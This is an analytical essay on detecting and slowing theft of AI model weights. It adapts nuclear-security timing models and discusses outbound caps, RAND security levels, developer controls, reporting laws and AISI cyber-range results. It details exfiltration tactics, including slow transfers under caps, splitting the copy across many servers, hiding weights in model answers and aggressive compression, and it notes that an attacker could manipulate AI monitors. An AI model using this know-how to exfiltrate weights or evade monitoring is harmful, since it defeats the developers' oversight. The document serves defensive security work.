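People who protect nuclear material have worked with this condition for decades. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training text, calls it the principle of timely detection. A system is effective only if guards learn of an intruder early enough to reach him before he completes the theft or sabotage.

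The critical detection point is the last point on an intruder's route where an alarm still gives the guards time to stop him. Training slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory show how to find it by counting back from the exit. In their example, the guards need 100 seconds to respond, while a thief needs 30 seconds to cross the last area before the fence and 10 to get over it. If the alarm goes off as he starts to cross that area, the guards will be a minute too late.

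The probability of interruption is the chance of detecting the intruder at or before the critical detection point. Sandia multiplies it by the chance that the guards stop the intruder once they reach him.

The same calculation works for a computer network. In this invented example, the defenders need six hours to contain an intruder:

| Intruder's step | Time left until he has the file | Chance that defenders notice |
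|---|---|---|
| Enters the network | 10 days | 20% |
| Steals an administrator's password | 4 days | 20% |
| Reaches the server that holds the file | 1 day | 20% |
| Starts copying | 2 hours | 90% |

The critical detection point is the intruder's arrival at the server. If the chances are independent, the defenders notice him by then with a probability of

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

The defenders would detect the intruder at one or more of the four steps in about 95% of thefts (1 − 0.8³ × 0.1). But they could prevent at most 49%, because their best alarm, on outgoing data, comes four hours too late to stop the theft. If their attempts to cut off an intruder work 80% of the time, they would prevent 39%.

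An intruder may also have several routes to the file. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) that a site judge itself by the route on which it is least likely to interrupt an intruder. By that standard, a network with excellent monitoring on its main servers and none on its backups would get a low score, which is appropriate if the backups contain the same file.

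*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) shows that guards can arrive too late because the alarm comes late, the barriers delay the intruder too little, or the guards are slow. Red-team tests have found all three problems in networks: alerts went unread, plain-text passwords saved the intruder time, and defenders responded slowly.

The IAEA's handbook on designing such systems adds that only delay after the first detection helps the response. If an outer defence holds up an intruder for a month but nobody notices him before he is through it, the defenders gain no extra time to respond. The handbook also treats detection as complete only when someone has assessed the alarm and found it genuine, which matches the strict definition of detection for networks.

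### How long copying takes

Transfer time is the size of a file divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Storing each weight in 4 bits makes the model somewhat less precise but cuts its size and transfer time to a quarter.

| Speed | Time at 16 bits (1 terabyte) | Time at 4 bits (250 gigabytes) | Latest useful detection at 16 bits, if containment takes a day |
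|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 22 hours before copying starts |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 2 hours before copying starts |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 8 days after it starts |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 92 days after it starts |

Containment took about a day in the GeoServer break-in, but that would be too slow against a thief who can send 100 megabits per second. On fast connections, defenders have to notice the intruder before he starts copying.

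Over 150 days, a thief could copy the full terabyte at about 0.6 megabits per second, or the 4-bit version at about 0.15. CISA's red team was on an agency's Windows network for five months without the defenders noticing, and the agency's tools failed to flag an afternoon of traffic at roughly six times the 0.6-megabit rate. A theft of this size might still have been noticed, because months of traffic give defenders many more chances to detect it than one afternoon does.

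The largest models may take longer to copy. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), an article about research by Roy Rinberg and four co-authors, estimated that the largest models' weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes. At 10 terabytes, all the copying times in the table would be ten times as long.

Better compression would shorten the times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could shrink a model's weights to a sixteenth of their size or less with little loss, if the thief then trained the copy further to restore it. Shrinking the weights to a sixteenth would cut 93 days to about 6. Their main experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, so applying the result to the largest models is an extrapolation, though the researchers saw signs that bigger models are easier to compress.

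They also calculated how transfer time affects the thief's chances. If the defenders have the same 1% chance of noticing him each day, he would complete a 93-day theft 39% of the time, a 23-day theft 79% of the time and a 6-day theft 94% of the time.

Brown and colleagues used a fixed daily chance of detection for simplicity. A faster transfer is probably easier to notice, but it also ends sooner. If defenders had a 50% chance per day of noticing a transfer at 100 megabits per second, the thief would finish about 53% of the time, because the transfer takes less than a day. That assumes defenders could stop the transfer as soon as they noticed it. If containment took a day, the thief would always succeed unless they had noticed him before the transfer began.

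Thieves can also split the theft across many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and has each one send a ten-thousandth of the weights. Even at one megabit per second per server, the whole terabyte would be copied out in about 13 minutes. Defenders who watch each server separately might see nothing odd, so they also need to watch the total sent by all the servers.

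### What an outbound limit buys

Defenders can slow a theft by capping how much data may leave. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) suggested this for AI models because their weights are far larger than most other secrets, such as emails or source code. A cap of about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or 0.25 megabits per second, would make a terabyte take at least a year to steal. The 4-bit version, at a quarter of the size, would still get out in three months.

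A cap moves the critical detection point later. In the four-step example, the defenders' alarm on outgoing data came too late because copying took only two hours. If a cap stretched the copying to 93 days, they could act on that alarm and prevent up to 95% of thefts instead of 49%. If slow copying were harder to notice, with only a 40% chance of detection, they could prevent up to 69%.

However, the owner can't set the cap below the amount of data that legitimately has to leave. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI's models produce a terabyte of text a day, about the size of one model. A cap at that level would delay a thief by only about a day. Compressing the text before it leaves and expanding it outside would allow a lower cap, extending the delay to 5 or 10 days for ordinary chat. A more extreme method could extend it to 250 days, but in tests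 it often failed to produce the right answer.

A thief who used the whole allowance would crowd out paying customers, as another commenter on the article pointed out, and somebody would presumably notice that the service had failed. To stay unnoticed, he can use only the spare capacity. If the cap is 1.2 terabytes a day and customers use 1 terabyte, he can take 0.2 terabytes a day, so he needs five days to copy 1 terabyte.

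He could instead hide the weights inside the model's answers to customers. To prevent this, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues recompute the answers on a separate trusted computer and look for text the model was unlikely to produce. In their test on a model with 30 billion weights, less than 0.5% of the text could carry hidden data without raising an alarm. This would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

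The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) relies on a cap even more heavily. It is for AI developers who want to withstand the most capable states. It would keep the most important weights in isolated enclaves, where hardware would limit outgoing data so strictly that a theft over the network would fail even if nobody noticed it. This works only if the weights are much larger than all the data that has to leave the enclave, so a developer could not simply run a busy public service inside it.

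A cap gives little protection if an intruder with an administrator's password can raise it remotely, which is a good reason to build it into separate hardware. The change may also go unnoticed. When CISA's red team altered the firewall rules on a domain controller, the agency's monitoring software missed it.

A network cap also does not stop anyone from carrying out a disk. A person who takes ten minutes to carry a one-terabyte disk out of the building moves the data at an average of 13 gigabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues' draft also requires staff to use encrypted disks or similar media for transfers above the cap, so disks would sometimes leave the enclave legitimately. It calls for two people to authorise critical operations on the weights, and for the strictest vetting and a two-person rule in the areas that hold them.

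A cap on outbound data transfer also leaves small files exposed. If the cap is low enough that a terabyte would take a year to copy out, 100 megabytes would still take less than an hour. Some of the add-on files that adapt a public model to a company's private needs are that small.

*HoneyFaces* (2016), a proposal for protecting databases of face images, gets around this by making the secret larger. It adds artificial faces until the file reaches 56.6 terabytes, which would take more than 14,000 years to send at 1,000 bits per second. The method works only if a thief can't tell the real faces from the artificial ones, since otherwise he would copy only the real ones.

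*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper on monitoring the data that enters and leaves AI computers, says that trying to keep every bit from escaping is likely futile. But very slow channels cannot carry bulk data, so defenders can tolerate some small leaks and still protect a model's weights.

### Measuring defence against theft

When an asset can be copied, the most useful detection rate is the share of intruders noticed before they can reach it. Testers can calculate this only if they record when the red team first had access to the asset, as well as when it entered the network and when somebody noticed it.

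Testers should also publish the time to containment, for the slow cases as well as the typical one. They should measure cutting off the outgoing connection separately from removing the intruder. Defenders may need weeks to find every foothold, but they can stop a network transfer in minutes if they know which connection to close and have permission to close it. A realistic test would include the managers who decide whether to interrupt the service.

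The third useful number is the share of outgoing transfers that defenders notice, by size and speed. The government catalogue of security controls that Thiergart and colleagues build on calls for regular tests of this kind. The Interior Department's inspectors ran similar tests by copying out made-up records. Published results should include how long each transfer took and whether anyone noticed it. Those details are missing for the 100-gigabyte download from a weapon system.

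Average dwell time can be seriously misleading. Imagine two sites where an intruder needs ten days to reach and copy a file, and where the defenders contain anyone they find within a day:

- At site A, they find each of ten intruders after five days.
- At site B, they find nine intruders after an hour and the tenth after 30 days.

Site B's average is about three days, compared with five for site A, and its median is far lower, but only site B loses the file.

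Even if every intruder had the same dwell time, it would not show whether detection came soon enough to stop a theft unless the transfer time was also known. Detection after 14 days, Mandiant's median, would be soon enough to stop a theft that takes 93 days but not one that takes two hours. Dwell time also leaves out the period between detection and containment, when the copying may continue.

### What late detection is still worth

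Detection can be useful even after the thief has everything. *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries*, Sicherman's paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists four benefits for nuclear material. Late detection can help find the cause of an alarm, avoid a wrong response to a hoax, speed up recovery of the material and, if there is no alarm, give some assurance that nobody has stolen anything.

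The third benefit doesn't apply to a copied file, because recovering one copy doesn't show that the thief has no others. Detection can still expose a hoax. If someone claims to have stolen a model and demands a ransom, good records of outgoing traffic may show whether the claim could be true.

Late detection is also harder for files than for nuclear material. Stolen material stays missing, so every inventory is another chance to discover the theft. If each daily check had an independent 50% chance of finding the loss, the chance of finding it within four days would be 94%. Sicherman warns, however, that an insider who has falsified one check may well get past the next. A copied file is still in its place, so an inventory doesn't reveal the theft. Defenders have to rely on logs, so the chance of discovering an old theft shrinks as the logs expire, unless the copy turns up elsewhere.

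An owner who knows what a thief took can limit the harm. A military command can change a plan that it knows an enemy has read, and an agency can warn the people whose records it lost. An AI developer has fewer options, because it cannot change the stolen copy. But it can protect its next model by closing the route the thief used. An undiscovered intruder could take every new version.

Late detection can also help identify the thief. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, hidden marks in a model's weights that help show where a copy came from, and found them cheap and reasonably hard to remove. They would help most if a stolen model appeared in public or investigators obtained a copy. If a government ran the stolen model only on its own secret computers, investigators might never be able to check it for a watermark.

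The prospect of discovery may deter some thieves. The IAEA's design handbook says potential attackers are deterred when they judge that their chance of success is too low or the risk to themselves too high. Late detection affects only the risk, so it should deter an employee who could go to prison more than a foreign intelligence service whose government would deny involvement. The handbook notes that deterrence is hard to measure, and that a lack of attacks does not prove it works.

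A stolen model also loses value as newer ones appear, which is why Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues worry less about thefts that take months or years. Suppose a model's value to a thief halves every six months. A theft that takes 93 days would give him a model worth 70% of its original value, and one that takes two years would leave him with 6%. Monitoring that forces a thief to copy slowly therefore reduces his gain even if nobody catches him.

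How much this helps depends on what the owner fears. A company that wants to stay ahead of a competitor loses less if the competitor gets last year's model. But if the owner fears that the model could help somebody build a weapon, newer models do not make the stolen one less dangerous.

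## What do AI developers say about detecting theft of model weights?

In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described more than 100 controls for protecting model weights, some to prevent intrusions and others to detect them. A list like this shows what a developer has installed, but not how often its defenders would notice a thief. The organisations in CISA's tests also had many controls, including alerts that nobody read.

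This question applies only to closed models, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, has no theft to detect.

### RAND's security levels

People who work on the subject often describe a developer's security using five levels, SL1 to SL5, from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. One of its authors, Dan Lahav, runs the security company Irregular. According to a summary on Irregular's website, the researchers identified 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They then defined the levels and outlined a set of protections that would roughly achieve each level.

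*Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety group FAR.AI, explains three of the security levels. A developer at SL1 can fend off only amateurs. One at SL3 can fend off criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and one at SL5 can fend off a state that has made the developer a priority target.

A level is therefore defined by which attackers should fail, not by how soon anyone would notice them. Two developers could both reach SL3, one because intruders rarely get in and the other because its defenders quickly find those who do. An intruder who did get in would be a greater threat to the first developer.

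A developer's monitoring could easily miss several of the attacks that RAND lists. Backups, researchers' own copies and files left over from training may contain the weights without the security team's knowledge, and stealing one of these would not set off an alarm on the main copy. According to the FAR.AI talk, some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops but will probably move them into data centres.

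A thief might also try to work out the weights from the model's answers, without breaking in. The thief's questions could look like an ordinary customer's. The experts RAND interviewed rated this method anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND noted that the huge number of weights would make it hard to extract them all without getting caught.

Defenders still need to detect intrusions on networks isolated from the internet. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET of 17 malware families that crossed into isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years. Many operated for years before anyone detected them.

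Many secret US networks automatically test whether data can get out to the internet, a practice RAND discusses under SL4. One expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on such networks, though that figure may be for each network or for many networks together. These tests can find an open route, but they don't show whether staff would notice a thief using it.

When the report came out, RAND urged developers to let fewer people access the weights, set up programmes against insider threats and hire outside red teams to imitate the relevant attackers. Restricting access should help detection as well as prevention. If only 20 employees need to open the weights, defenders can check every access, which they couldn't do with 2,000 employees.

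RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It lists 44 kinds of attack and defines a separate set of five security levels. An employee can give away some of these secrets in a short conversation, so there may be no large transfer for defenders to notice. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues develops the highest level for weights in more detail.

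### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic's 2025 controls are part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model had to meet this standard unless the company could show that the model's capabilities were below a set threshold. The company then had to judge whether the weights were "highly protected" against theft by non-state attackers.

"Highly protected" is an overall judgement that does not specify how many intrusions defenders may miss or how quickly they must respond. The restriction to non-state attackers makes the military exercises more comparable, because their red teams seldom imitated the most capable states.

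The controls cover an intruder's whole route, from the first entry through lateral movement to copying out the weights. Anthropic named several of them:

- A second person has to authorise access to the weights. A thief with one stolen password would need help, and his request might make a colleague suspicious. This works less well if the colleague approves so many requests that he stops reading them.
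- Computers run only approved programs. DOT&E found that defenders caught red teams far more often when the teams had to bring in unauthorised tools. A thief who can manage with the approved programs avoids this problem.
- Staff follow stricter procedures for changing systems, which should make an unexplained change stand out.
- Limits on outbound bandwidth restrict how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights.

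Anthropic said that other security-conscious organisations already followed the first three practices. The bandwidth limits were more specific to model weights, because they rely on the files being large, and Anthropic called them "preliminary". A limit can also help defenders detect theft, since a transfer that runs at the maximum rate for days is suspicious in itself.

In its report on the new measures, Anthropic acknowledged that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect" and said it hoped to improve it quickly. In its policy, Anthropic also called for audits of whether the controls worked and for regular independent tests by expert red teams. Such tests could provide evidence of how well the controls work, which a list of controls does not. But they would provide little evidence about detection if the defenders knew the red team was coming.

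### OpenAI's figures on misuse

OpenAI has published numbers on customers misusing its models, which is a different problem from weight theft. In September 2026 it reported that, in its tests, its Astra model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyber attacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also given its monitoring systems more context on the users it considered high-risk.

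These safeguards would do little against someone who had stolen the weights. OpenAI monitors accounts on its own service, but a thief could run a copy on his own computers without an account. The copy would keep the refusals, which come from training, but the thief could try to train them away. Getting better at catching misuse therefore doesn't necessarily make a developer better at catching theft.

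OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level in its safety framework. Models at that level can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Anyone who stole a model with those abilities could use it to break into other organisations.

### When the reporting deadlines start

California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, but the reporting deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident.

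California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). They must report sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. The law covers accessing, copying or changing a model's weights without authorisation, but only if this results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt would not have to report it under this part of the law. If the stolen model later contributed to an injury, the developer might never learn of the link.

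New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

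The difference matters while defenders are still investigating. Suppose they see a suspicious transfer on Monday and confirm on Friday that it contained model weights. If both laws cover the theft and Monday's evidence was enough for a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is Thursday, the day before the confirmation, while California's 15 days start on Friday.

Both deadlines depend on somebody noticing the theft. If a developer took 122 days to discover it, the median for espionage in Mandiant's 2025 cases, a 72-hour deadline would fall on day 125 and a 15-day deadline on day 137. The shorter deadline would bring the report forward by 12 days, but most of the delay comes before either deadline starts. It is also unclear whether, under the New York rule, a developer has "learned" of a theft when its software has recorded an alert that nobody has read.

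According to the policy-tracking firm MultiState (2025), SB 53 also requires large developers to identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which comes closer to a duty to detect theft. But a theft counts as such an incident only after it has caused death or injury, so a developer could comply without being good at detecting theft, as long as it learns about the resulting harm.

Incident reports of this kind can't provide a detection rate either, because developers can't report thefts they miss and California's definition leaves out attempts that defenders stopped in time. If the state received no reports of stolen weights for five years, developers might have excellent security, or they might be very poor at detecting theft.

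### What the AI Security Institute measured

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes this as a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed an attack on a small, weakly defended test network. Zero Energy had stronger protections and, unlike the earlier network, no deliberately planted way in.

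The models had to take control of the Windows systems in the fictional company's research domain. They started with a connection to the network but no passwords for it, and nobody helped them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
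|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs succeeded, but with so few runs, the true success rate on this network could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence.

Security software was running on the simulated company's computers, but Zorz reports that there was no security operations centre and that neither people nor AI responded to incidents. The 23 successful runs therefore should not be counted as missed intrusions. They show that automatic protection alone did not stop the models, but not whether a defender who read the alerts would have noticed the models, or how soon.

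Avoiding detection also mattered little in these tests. In an earlier report, AISI noted that its test networks had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. The same models might take longer on a network with defenders, because an attacker may need to work more slowly to avoid detection.

Other features of the test make the times hard to apply to real networks. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and the testers had switched off some of Windows' protections for passwords. The models only had to obtain an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), so the times don't include finding and copying a large file. The network also had no real users, so it would be a poor place to measure detection even if AISI added defenders. On a real network, defenders would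 have to pick out the attack from a lot of harmless activity.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards against cyber misuse disabled, so the results do not describe what ordinary customers can do. They may be closer to what a thief could do with stolen weights.

### Faster attacks

If real attacks took as long as these runs, some of defenders' current routines would be too slow. Suppose staff review their alerts once a day, and an attack is equally likely to start at any hour. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would always overlap with at least one review. One lasting 15.4 hours would finish before the next review 36% of the time, and one lasting 5.3 hours would do so 78% of the time. When a review came in time, defenders would still have to recognise the attack and contain it before it finished.

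Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 30% on medium challenges, up from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Irregular also set 22 narrower challenges in attacking simulated networks, exploiting flaws and evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. That total combines all three skills, so it doesn't show how well the model would hide from people watching a network.

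Low cost helps attackers too, because they can try more often. If defenders had a 90% chance of catching each attack, independently of the others, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten attacks got through unnoticed. At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, ten attempts would cost $1,680. This calculation fits an attacker who tries ten different organisations better than one who repeatedly attacks the same organisation, whose chances would be lower because defenders who catch one attempt will look harder for the next.

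Real attackers have begun to use AI in this way. As of September 2026, attacks had not yet risen comparably with that summer's record number of software patches (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. It said AI made attackers faster and more persistent and let them work on a larger scale at lower cost (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But it also said none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. If so, defenders mostly need to do familiar things faster, such as reading alerts and disabling stolen passwords.

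### AI on the defenders' side

AI can help defenders before an attack. In a two-week trial, AISI used several models to look for misconfigurations in a test version of its own cloud platform, and fixed several real problems the models found. Such fixes may slow intruders down or make them easier to detect, but the trial did not test whether AI can detect them.

The most obvious use of AI in detection is sorting alarms. In the earlier example of a network with a million events a day, a detector raised 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and checking them all took 21 analysts. Suppose an AI model dismisses 90% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismisses 10% of the true ones. That leaves about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones, which three analysts could check in a day. The defenders would lose about one true alarm in ten, but they would check the rest. These error rates are invented,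 and the benefit would shrink quickly if the model tended to dismiss alarms from the stealthiest attacks.

RAND warned in 2024 that if a developer relies on AI to recognise malicious network traffic, an attacker could manipulate that AI as one step in stealing model weights.

Sorting alarms faster does not help much if nobody is allowed to act on them. Martin reported that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that automated defences would struggle to keep up. An attacker loses little if his software crashes a server, but a defender who lets software disconnect servers automatically may shut down his own organisation's service because of a false alarm. He therefore has good reason to have a person make that decision. If an attack takes five hours, waiting for that person may use up much of the time available to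 stop it.

Cheap AI attackers could make detection easier to measure. A hundred runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost would total about $16,800, while the Pentagon's assessment of a single large exercise cost at least $400,000 in 2020, though that paid for much more than the attack. A developer could attack its own network at random times throughout the year, without telling its defenders, and record how many attacks they noticed and when. The runs would not be independent, because they would use the same model and the defenders might learn to recognize its methods. Testers would need to vary the models and methods, and someone would have to keep the attacking model within the limits of the test.
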